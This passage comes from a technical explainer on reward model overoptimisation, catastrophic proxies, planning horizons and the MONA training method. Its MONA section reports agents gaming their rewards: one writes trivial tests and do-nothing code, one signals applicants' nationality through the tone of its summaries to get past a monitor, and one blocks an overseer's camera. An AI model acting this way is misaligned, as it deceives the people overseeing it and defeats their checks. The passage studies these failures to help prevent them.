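| Greedy (keeps one partial sentence) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search (keeps ten) | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The model gave its highest score to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A larger and better model still did so for 25.8% of sentences. The translation programs had worked because their searches usually failed to find the highest-scoring output.

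Researchers have explained this in several ways. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, attributed it partly to label smoothing, a training technique that stops a model from becoming fully confident in any token. On their average figures for German to English, a correct 20-word translation has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 without smoothing, and an empty one about 1 in 7,600. With smoothing, the correct translation drops to about 1 in 27,000 and the empty one only to about 1 in 12,000, so the empty one becomes more likely. The small loss of confidence at each token compounds over 20 words but applies only once to an empty output.

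The other cause was the end-of-sentence marker. Every training sentence ended with the same marker, so the models gave it some probability at every position, even the start. When Shi and colleagues used a different end marker for each sentence length, the share of German-to-English translations that were empty fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the search for a single most probable output. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence. Depending on the languages and the kind of text, at most a third of the sentences had an empty translation among their samples, and usually only one. The models' probabilities were a fair description of how people translate, even though the single most probable output was often useless. Eikema and Aziz propose choosing the candidate most similar, on average, to the other samples. An empty output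 scores badly because it resembles none of them.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the explanation closest to the counting example. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2^100 equally good abstracts, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2^100 and each bad text ε/10. A good abstract is the most probable output only if ε is below about 10/2^100, or 7.9 × 10^(−30). For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the limit is one third. The tolerable fraction of bad examples is roughly inversely proportional to the number of good answers, which grows exponentially with length. Random sampling from the same model would produce a bad text only a fraction ε of the time.

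These explanations are compatible. Shi and colleagues' data contained no empty translations, so contamination cannot have caused the fault there, but smoothing and the shared end marker had the same effect as a little noise. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty output fell as the source sentence got longer, but not exponentially, as it would have had to in order to prevent the fault. They also found the fault in LLaMA-7B, a general language model whose most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of prompts. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained to follow instructions. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B's most probable reply was not empty asked for a fact with a single right answer.

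When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to outputs as long as the human translation, it scored 37.9 on about half of the test set, slightly better than beam search's 37.0. But a program doesn't know the right length in advance, and a looser rule requiring only a quarter of the source length still produced many translations that were too short. Some of the LLaMA models' top-scoring replies were empty, and others just repeated the prompt. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that translation systems built on language models still commonly use narrow beams, and cites earlier findings that quality falls beyond a certain beam width.

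The evaluator in this case was a model's probability, which nobody had trained to measure quality, so the size of the failure does not carry over to reward models. But the same kind of failure can happen with them. Here, one bad output among some 10^90 was enough to ruin the result, while searches that missed it worked well.

### When good plans share the top score

Both examples so far assume that the faulty plan scores higher than every good one. Many evaluators give only a pass or a fail, as unit tests do for a program, so a faulty plan that passes only ties with the good ones. If 1% of plans deserve a pass and one in a million passes by mistake, a search that picks at random among the passing plans gets a faulty one about once in 10,000 tries, however many plans it examines.

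*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) describes the limit for a system that keeps drawing answers until a verifier accepts one. The chance that the accepted answer is right approaches the verifier's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct. That share depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the verifier. If the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, then:

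| Chance that one attempt is right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The same verifier is excellent on easy tasks and nearly useless on very hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematical reasoning, calls this false positive amplification. It proves that the expected chance that the first accepted answer to a problem is wrong rises with the number of attempts needed to get it. Human experts who rechecked a sample of accepted answers found the same pattern.

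This limits the value of extra attempts even when they cost nothing. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) tested language models on programming tasks and counted each faulty program that passed the tests as a loss. The best number of attempts was finite and often very low. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be faulty. The effect came mostly from tasks with poor unit tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on two benchmarks with more thorough tests and on a set of competition problems. It again found that a model's accuracy on a single attempt was correlated with its rate of false passes.

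A pass-or-fail evaluator therefore degrades more gently than one that ranks plans on a fine scale. With a fine scale, the system picks the plan with the highest score, so one overrated plan can be chosen even if its lead is tiny. With a pass mark, a plan that passes by mistake is only one candidate among all those that deserve to pass, and it becomes a serious risk only when those are scarce. However, a pass-or-fail evaluator can't distinguish a good plan from an excellent one.

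### Catastrophic proxies

In the counting example, the plan the evaluator rates highest is bad, but not necessarily the worst. Cross and colleagues asked how accurate an evaluator must be to rule out the worst outcome. They write about states of the world, but their analysis also applies to plans if each plan leads to one state.

They call a proxy U catastrophic for true value V if the average true value falls to its minimum as optimisation power grows without limit. This must hold for every starting distribution that gives all plans some chance, and for every search method that concentrates on the top scores as its power grows. A weaker version requires only that true value ends up at or below some chosen level η.

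Their theorem for a finite world concerns N plans scored between 0 and 1. Developers use a test to ensure that the proxy U differs from the true value V on at most a fraction β of the plans. If the plans differ in true value and V is below 1 for all of them, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/N.

The proof has two cases. If β is at least 1/N, the test permits one error, so U can agree with V on every plan except the worst, which it scores as 1. Every sufficiently strong search then selects that plan. If β is below 1/N, the test permits no errors, so U equals V and is harmless.

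In the train junction example, the evaluator is wrong about one plan in four, so β would have to be below 1/4 to rule that evaluator out. A yard with 20 two-way switches has 1,048,576 settings, and one with 40 has about 1.1 trillion. The test would have to confirm the score of every setting to exclude every catastrophic proxy.

The requirement is looser if some plans are perfect. Suppose that M plans have a true value of 1 and that true value takes at least three levels. A catastrophic proxy can then pass the test if and only if β is at least (M + 1)/N. A perfect plan that kept its score of 1 would tie for first, and some search would choose it. A catastrophic proxy therefore has to underrate all M perfect plans as well as overrate a terrible one. If 1% of plans are perfect, the proxy must misjudge more than 1% of plans, however long the horizon.

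This reassurance has two weaknesses. First, Cross and colleagues point out that a proxy which isn't catastrophic by their definition can still lead to a bad result under some searches. With a single error, the crash ties with the perfect plans, and a search that breaks ties badly will choose it. Second, the result assumes that scores have a maximum. A reward model's scores have no fixed maximum, so a single error can give a bad plan a higher score than all the perfect ones.

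In a continuous world, no level of accuracy short of perfection excludes a catastrophic proxy. Here the states fill a cube with n dimensions, and both U and V are continuous and reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The test draws states from a probability density and checks that U and V rarely differ by more than a tolerance α, where "rarely" means with probability below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every V, and for every α and β however small, some catastrophic proxy passes. They construct it as follows:

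1. Start from V and trim its extremes slightly, by less than α, so that no state scores quite 0 or 1.
2. At the worst state, add a spike that rises to 1. This is now the only state with the top score.
3. Somewhere else, add a spike that falls to 0, which is needed only so that U covers the full range.
4. Narrow both spikes until a random draw lands in them with probability below β.

As the search gets stronger, its choices gather around the tip of the first spike, where true value is zero.

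Such a spike looks contrived, and Cross and colleagues agree that it is not a natural function for an agent to learn. But in a space with many dimensions, the spike can be wide and still fill very little of the volume. If the worst state lies at the centre of a cube with 100 dimensions, a ball centred there and touching the walls takes up less than one part in 10^69 of the cube's volume. Tests on states drawn uniformly would almost certainly miss it, but a search that climbs towards higher scores could enter it from many directions.

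These theorems establish that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Suppose the evaluator at the junction makes one mistake that gives the top score to one of the four settings at random. The trains then have a 25% chance of crashing, and the average true value is 0.5. In a yard with 20 switches and a single disastrous setting, one random mistake has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster. More often, the search would settle on a setting of ordinary quality, which wastes the search effort but does no special harm.

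Real mistakes are not random, so that calculation doesn't settle the matter either. Cross and colleagues explain that calculating a probability would require a distribution over the proxies that training might produce. A natural candidate is one that favours simple functions, since there is evidence that machine learning tends towards them. But the probability it gives to any particular function depends on the language used to measure simplicity. Their theorems do justify the narrower conclusion that a low rate of disagreement on sampled plans cannot by itself show that an evaluator is safe under unlimited search. They also prove a theorem about proxies that include everything people care about but weigh it wrongly.

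### How much information a safe evaluator needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the stronger claim that, under their assumptions, every evaluator with too little information about the designers' preferences leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe on average. They consider evaluators that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Designers can correct any one such fault after finding it, but there may be too many to find.

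They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold t, set between two baselines. One is the performance of an agent with no information about its surroundings, such as a robot run by an untrained network. It falls over and achieves nothing, good or bad. The other is the performance of a highly capable agent that maximises an objective unrelated to human preferences. This agent rearranges the world in ways that are probably much worse.

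The bound applies to the mutual information between the evaluator and the designers' true preferences, which is the number of bits about those preferences that the evaluator contains. Designers cannot convey that much in a shorter message of fixed length. For the agent to perform at or above the threshold,

information ≥ (1/a) × d(t, w), where d(t, w) = t log₂(t/w) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − w)).

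The function d is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that does so with probability w. The baseline w is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the value of a for the most attainable outcome.

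The factor d(t, w) grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, which is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. The factor 1/a is there because the designers write the evaluator before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable, so it has to rank other safe outcomes high in case the first is out of reach. If each is attainable with probability a, the agent will have to go through about 1/a of them before it finds one it can achieve.

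Marklund and colleagues prove a toy version that shows why the two factors multiply. In it, each outcome is safe with probability w, independently of the others, and attainable with probability a.

1. Let L = 1/a, and put each outcome at random into one of L groups. Then draw one group at random and make exactly its outcomes attainable. Each outcome is still attainable with probability a.
2. The agent picks the outcome with the highest score in the attainable group. Its chance of a safe result is therefore the share of groups whose top-scoring outcome is safe.
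3. Without information about the designers' preferences, the top-scoring outcome in a group is safe with probability w. Raising that probability to t takes at least d(t, w) bits.
4. What is safe in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the costs add up. An uneven effort across groups saves nothing, because d is convex. The total is at least L × d(t, w).

For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, d is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, a safe evaluator needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, smaller than a typical phone photo.

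| Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10^15 | 290 terabytes |

Human judgements would supply even the smallest of these amounts slowly. A comparison between two outcomes yields at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible, and designers can also convey preferences through written text. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if attainability is far lower than one in a million. Making safe outcomes rarer has much less effect, since d rises only from 2.3 bits to 9 if the baseline falls from 0.01 to one in a million.

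Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total differently, by supposing that an outcome, as a full record of everything the coding agent will observe, might take terabytes to specify, and that a contingency plan would list millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own analysis, d reflects how much information it takes to identify some safe outcome, not a particular one. With a threshold of 0.5, d would reach a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^(16 trillion) were safe. Safe outcomes might be that rare among raw records, since almost every possible string of data is noise. But most of the terabyte would then describe what ordinary logs and messages look like, which an agent can learn without being told anyone's preferences.

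A single reliable outcome can also lower the bound. If the agent can always switch itself off and observe nothing more, and this counts as one outcome, then attainability is 1 and the bound drops to 2.3 bits.

### Similar outcomes

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good would not help predict the reward of another, even if the two differed only in the time stamp on one log entry. Every learned evaluator depends on the opposite assumption, that similar things have similar value. Without it, no amount of training data could help with new cases. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

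They respond with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards in different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but *a* is now the chance that a capable agent can reach some outcome in a given cell. A cell is at least as easy to reach as any outcome in it, so the bound either stays the same or falls.

How far it falls depends on whether similar outcomes are attainable together. For example, a cell might contain a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.

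- If all of them are attainable or none are, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits.
- If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them with a probability of 63%, and the bound drops to 3.7 bits.

Marklund and colleagues assume the first case for their coding agent, reasoning that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. They conclude that generalisation is unlikely to overcome the problem.

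That assumption is reasonable for some differences. If a drug that cures a disease is impossible, a slightly different drug that cures it is probably impossible too. The assumption is doubtful, though, for the details that make individual outcomes so hard to attain. A complete record of a coding agent's future includes the wording and arrival time of every request, which the agent doesn't control. Almost any particular record is unattainable because the users will write something else. But a record with the same working software and the requests users actually send may be attainable, and people would value it just as much. Cells that ignore such details would be far easier to reach than any single record.

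The bound therefore matters when a task requires safe outcomes of different kinds, each is unlikely to be attainable, and knowledge about one doesn't carry over to the next. Nobody has measured how many such kinds a real task involves. An assessor would have to estimate that number to apply the theorem, since it can't be inferred from the length of a complete record.

The theorem also covers only evaluators that the designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. If the designers in the toy version could wait until they knew which group was attainable, they would need to supply information about only that group, roughly 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that agents keep learning about preferences as they work, by asking about outcomes whose value is uncertain. They also prove that even a very uninformative evaluator can improve results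 if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

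## Choose how far ahead the system plans

Planning further ahead multiplies the number of plans that an evaluator has to score correctly and makes each plan harder to score. A system usually scores a plan by predicting what its actions will lead to and adding up the value of the results. Each prediction starts from the one before it, so an early mistake can make all the later predictions wrong.

### How prediction errors add up

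Suppose the system has a learned world model, which takes a situation and an action and gives probabilities for what happens next. Each step of a plan earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a plan of H steps is worth at most H. For any event at the next step, the model's probability is within e of the true one. The simulation lemma, which limits the error in a plan's value, follows in four steps.

1. Run the plan in the model and in the world side by side. At each step, the two runs diverge with a probability of at most e.
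2. After t steps, the probability that they have diverged is at most te.
3. Until they diverge, they earn the same rewards. Afterwards, their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The expected reward after t steps is therefore wrong by at most te.
4. Adding up these errors for t from 0 to H − 1 gives eH(H − 1)/2, or about eH²/2.

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that this overcounts, because runs that have already separated cannot separate again. The probability that the runs are still together after t steps is at least (1 − e)^t, which lowers the limit to H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e. With e = 0.001, the two formulas give these values:

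| Steps | Highest possible value | Error by eH²/2 | Error by the exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 9,000 |

A model that is nearly exact over ten steps can be almost worthless over 10,000. This can happen, for example, if a machine earns 1 per step forever but the model gives it a 0.1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step. The error is smaller in most tasks, because errors partly cancel and many wrong actions do little harm.

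Lobel and Parr also show that the plan the model rates highest can be worse than the truly best plan by up to twice this error, since the model may underrate the best plan and overrate the chosen one. Misjudging rewards causes much less error than mispredicting what happens next. If the model predicts events perfectly but misjudges each step's reward by 0.001, its estimate of the total reward over 1,000 steps is off by at most 1.

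### Why a planner does worse than an average plan

In the simulation lemma, e is the model's largest error anywhere. Developers usually measure the model's average error on data they have collected, and that average can be far smaller than e.

A delivery robot's model might be exact except that it shows one locked door in 1,000 as open. A random plan that tries 100 doors has about a 10% chance of including one of these doors. A planner compares all the routes and picks the shortest, so if one of these doors would make a good shortcut, the planner will choose a route through it. The error averages 0.001 per door, but it is 1 at the doors that create these false shortcuts.

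*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that allows for this. Its limit has one term for the model's error on the data and another for how far the planner's behaviour departs from the behaviour that produced the data. A planner has to depart from past behaviour to improve on it, which increases the second term and loosens the limit.

Recent world models still have this weakness. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examined released models that predict in a compressed representation of camera images, and two common planners that sample many action sequences and refine the best. The planners sometimes returned adversarial inputs, which are plans that score highly by exploiting a fault in the model, and the models could not detect them. Clipping the actions removed only some of these plans.

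A more accurate model is not always better for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst of the three for long-range planning. Its sharper predictions may have led the planner to commit to extreme actions, but the versions also differed in how much past context they used, so a comparison of only three cannot establish the cause.

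*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a model ranks two policies in the wrong order. If the policies can vary continuously, the model misorders some pair unless it ranks all policies exactly as they rank in the world or rates them all equal. This is true even among policies close to the best. An assessor can still limit the size of these reversals.

That limit uses the effective horizon. Many planners have no fixed cut-off but multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Their effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and 0.99 to 100. For a given tolerance, there is a longest horizon at which one policy cannot be better in the model by more than the tolerance while the other is better in the world by more than the tolerance. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives these horizons.

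| Model error per step | Tolerance of 1 | Tolerance of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 37 steps |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 106 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 322 steps |

A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(tolerance/error). Doubling the horizon at the same tolerance therefore requires cutting the model's error to a quarter.

### A shorter horizon guards against overfitting

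People often shorten the planning horizon to save computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a shorter horizon can also improve results, even when computation is unlimited. They distinguish the horizon over which success is measured, which is fixed, from the horizon the planner uses, which can be changed.

Their explanation is that a shorter horizon leaves fewer policies for the planner to select. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the model's predictions make no difference, and with known rewards and no ties, only one policy can come out best. As γ rises, predictions matter more, so wrong ones can make more policies look best, and every policy that was selectable at a lower γ remains selectable. In a world with ten states and two actions, the number of selectable policies grows from one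 to at least 256 out of 1,024. Selecting from a large set on little data leads to overfitting, where the chosen policy fits chance patterns in the data.

If h is the planner's effective horizon, rewards are at most 1, and the model comes from n observations of each action in each state, their limit on the loss can be written as

loss ≤ (task horizon − h) + 2h² × √(L / 2n),

where L grows with the logarithm of the number of selectable policies. The first term is the price of short-sightedness, and the second is the price of trusting a wrong model. If L stays fixed, the h that minimises the sum is proportional to √n, so four times the data justifies twice the horizon. The formula is too loose to supply an actual number. With 10,000 observations of each action in a ten-state world and a task horizon of 100, it recommends planning about ten steps ahead while allowing a loss of 95 out of 100.

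Experiments support planning less far ahead when data is limited. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. As the planning horizon grew, results inside the learned model kept improving, but results in the true world improved and then got worse. The best discount factor γ averaged no more than about 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of about three steps, compared with 100 for the task itself. The best γ rose with more data.

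Such short horizons are partly due to the test worlds, where each action leads at random to one of five states and looking far ahead gains little. Short horizons do much more harm in tasks with delayed rewards. An agent that looks ten steps ahead will never give up reward now for a larger one at step eleven. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit the loss from short horizons when the model is accurate.

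Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when the model was accurate but the search was incomplete. On the RockSample benchmark, they tested a planner that estimates values from sampled runs. An intermediate planning depth always did best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### Replanning and learned value estimates

A system can take only the first action of a plan, observe the result and plan again, which stops prediction errors from building up beyond one planning horizon. *HaM-World* (2026) tested such a planner with different horizons on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, results on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the standard six, and planning took several times as long.

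These short horizons can work on long tasks because many planners add a learned estimate of the value of what happens after the last planned step. TD-MPC2, a widely used planner of this kind, looks three steps ahead in its official configuration. The value estimate is also an evaluator, and the planner will favour plans that lead to situations the estimate overrates. Shortening the horizon reduces the error from predicting events but puts more weight on the value estimate, so an assessor has to test both the predictions and the estimate.

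The best planning horizon may vary with the situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) trained a planner to estimate how much model error builds up around each state and to plan less far ahead where that error was large. The planner learned more efficiently than the baselines. Other methods penalise plans on which several models disagree, or start short predictions from real data. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, notes that such methods give up any improvement that lies beyond the model's data. It instead stages likely failures offline for an expert to annotate, and retrains the model on situations the planner reaches.

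### Training on forecasts instead of outcomes

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have no explicit world model or planning step, but training still optimises its actions over some horizon. Ordinary training reinforces an action for all the rewards that follow it, so the agent can learn an early action whose only use is to make a later evaluation easier to pass. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to earn the undeserved reward.

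MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training maximises

immediate reward + approval,

and ignores everything the agent earns later. Approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes it without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, such an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by misleading the person who gives it.

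MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of continuing with the best possible policy. If the approval equals the value of continuing as a particular expert would, MONA finds a policy at least as good as the expert's. Approval therefore has the same role as the learned value estimate in a short-horizon planner.

#### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, they gave both methods the same rewards.

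In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agents trained on 649 problems and were evaluated on 500. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate, thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.

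In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.4. MONA scored about that. The ordinary agent scored higher with almost no penalties, because it had learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and MONA's did not.

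The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid them. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box pushed in, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can collect two rewards by blocking the camera with one box and pushing both into the hole. Because the grid is small, the researchers could vary the training horizon from 1 to 50 steps.

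- With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did what the designers wanted. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more common.
- With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking.
- When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published data for a version with a neural network, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. Under MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. An agent that blocked the camera every time at the start of training also stopped doing so under MONA.

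This is good evidence for the mechanism, since only the training horizon differed between otherwise matched language-model runs. It is weaker evidence about long agent tasks, because the language-model settings had two steps each and the researchers designed all three settings to contain a tempting hack. In a fourth setting, an auction between two agents, ordinary training did not produce the collusion they expected, so the researchers could not test whether MONA prevents it.

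#### What approval may depend on

The protection fails if approval depends on outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to sway that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected decisions.

The MONA paper ranks ways of producing approval by risk. One of the safest is to have an overseer predict an action's usefulness from their own understanding. A prediction market would draw on more knowledge, but its traders might foresee a high reward without reporting that it would come from a hack. If the overseer waits for the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

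In practice, approval for a large system would have to come from a learned model. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox and saw no hacking in the best run, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. These pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the hack either, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

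#### The cost and the gaps

MONA gives up good plans that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so they would not have approved it. Rejecting such a move in Go would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. With an imperfect evaluator, however, the move might score highly because of an error in the evaluator. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought monitoring was enough for the systems of the time and intended MONA for more capable ones.

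Several failures remain possible under MONA:

- **Hacks within one step.** In the programming setting, the agent could have written code that simply listed the expected answer to each test. A chatbot that flatters its user also needs only one step.
- **Hacks by accident.** An action that earns approval for good reasons may also happen to set up a later hack. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and one looking two steps ahead earns −91, so even the rule that longer horizons earn more reward has exceptions.
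- **Hacks from another source.** MONA removes an incentive that training would create, but a model may pursue a hack because of goals it acquired elsewhere.

### Scoring steps and scoring outcomes

Long agent tasks often have a reward only for the final result. Wang and colleagues identify this as a cause of reward hacking, because nothing constrains the steps in between. One remedy is to score each step, and developers train reward models to do this. But agents can also pass a check on their procedure without doing the work. Wang and colleagues describe agents that call a required tool and then ignore its output.

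MONA's experiments show that scoring each step does not by itself prevent hacking. The ordinary agents also received a score for each step, but they learned to hack because training credited the first step with rewards from the second. An assessor should therefore find out how far back training carries a reward, as well as how often the system gives one. The source of the step scores also matters, because some developers label a step by how often attempts that continue from it succeed. This saves human effort but makes the score depend on the outcome again.

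### Setting the horizon and noticing that it is too long

An assessor can start by estimating how much foresight the task needs. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) finds the planning length beyond which more information about the future adds no profit, even with perfect forecasts. Planning further than that adds error without any benefit. The rule √(tolerance/error) then gives a rough second limit. The assessor should measure the error in situations the planner reaches, because the average error on the training data will usually be too low.

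The next step is to try several horizons on the real task or a trusted simulator, keeping the model and the amount of search fixed, and compare the true results. If that is impractical, the assessor can divide the recorded data into parts, plan at each horizon with a model built from some of them, and score the resulting policy with a model built from the rest. Jiang and colleagues found that this method gave a nearly optimal horizon at every data size they tried. They warn that a small test set can favour short-sighted policies.

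Several signs suggest that a horizon is too long:

- The predicted value of the chosen plans keeps rising with the horizon, but their true results level off or fall.
- Models trained on different halves of the data agree about ordinary plans and disagree about the chosen one.
- The chosen plan depends on situations that are rare or absent in the data.
- During training, reward rises while scores on a separate test that the agent cannot influence stay flat or fall.

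When results take years to appear, or nobody can judge them, the first and last checks are unavailable. It is then safer to divide the task into steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately, each too small to do unacceptable harm, and to train the agent on forecasts of how useful each step will be. Replanning after every step helps only if the agent can still recover from the step it has just taken, so an irreversible decision needs its own review even when the planning horizon is short. Shortening the horizon also doesn't weaken the search at each step, so some proposals instead have the agent pick each action at random from among the better ones.

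## Measure overoptimisation in a trained reward model

An assessor can use theory to work out the conditions under which true value falls, but has to measure how strong the search must be before this happens with a particular reward model. That measurement requires reliable judgements of thousands of outputs. Collecting so many from people is too expensive, so researchers usually use a second, more trusted evaluator instead.

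### The gold-evaluator method

Researchers call the trusted evaluator the gold evaluator and the reward model under test the proxy. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a gold evaluator, usually a much larger model than the proxy, and treat its scores as true value.
2. Sample pairs of outputs from the starting model and let the gold evaluator mark the better one in each pair.
3. Train the proxy on these marked pairs.
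4. Optimise against the proxy in stages, by raising n in best-of-n or by training for longer. The gold evaluator must have no influence on this step.
5. At each stage, score the outputs with both evaluators and plot the two averages against optimisation strength.

The proxy's curve normally keeps rising. If the gold curve peaks and then falls, the peak marks the strength beyond which more search does harm.

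For best-of-n, one large pool of outputs is enough to draw the whole curve. Sort N outputs from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The chance that output number i has the top proxy score in a random group of n is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score for each n up to N. In a pool of four with n = 2, the weights are 3/6 for the output with the highest proxy score, 2/6 for the next, 1/6 for the third and zero for the lowest.

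An assessor who already has a reward model can skip steps 2 and 3 and apply the gold evaluator to the outputs that this model selects. That tests the model in use, but part of the gap will come from disagreement between the gold evaluator and the people who labelled the training data.

### The laws for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues established the method in 2022. Their gold evaluator was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They shifted all scores so that the starting model's average was zero.

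With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast true value rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's faults reduce the gain. Both depend on the proxy and on the search method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted new results well up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

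Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

As an example with invented constants, take α = 1 and β = 0.25, so that best-of-n gains d(1 − 0.25d).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true value |
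|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
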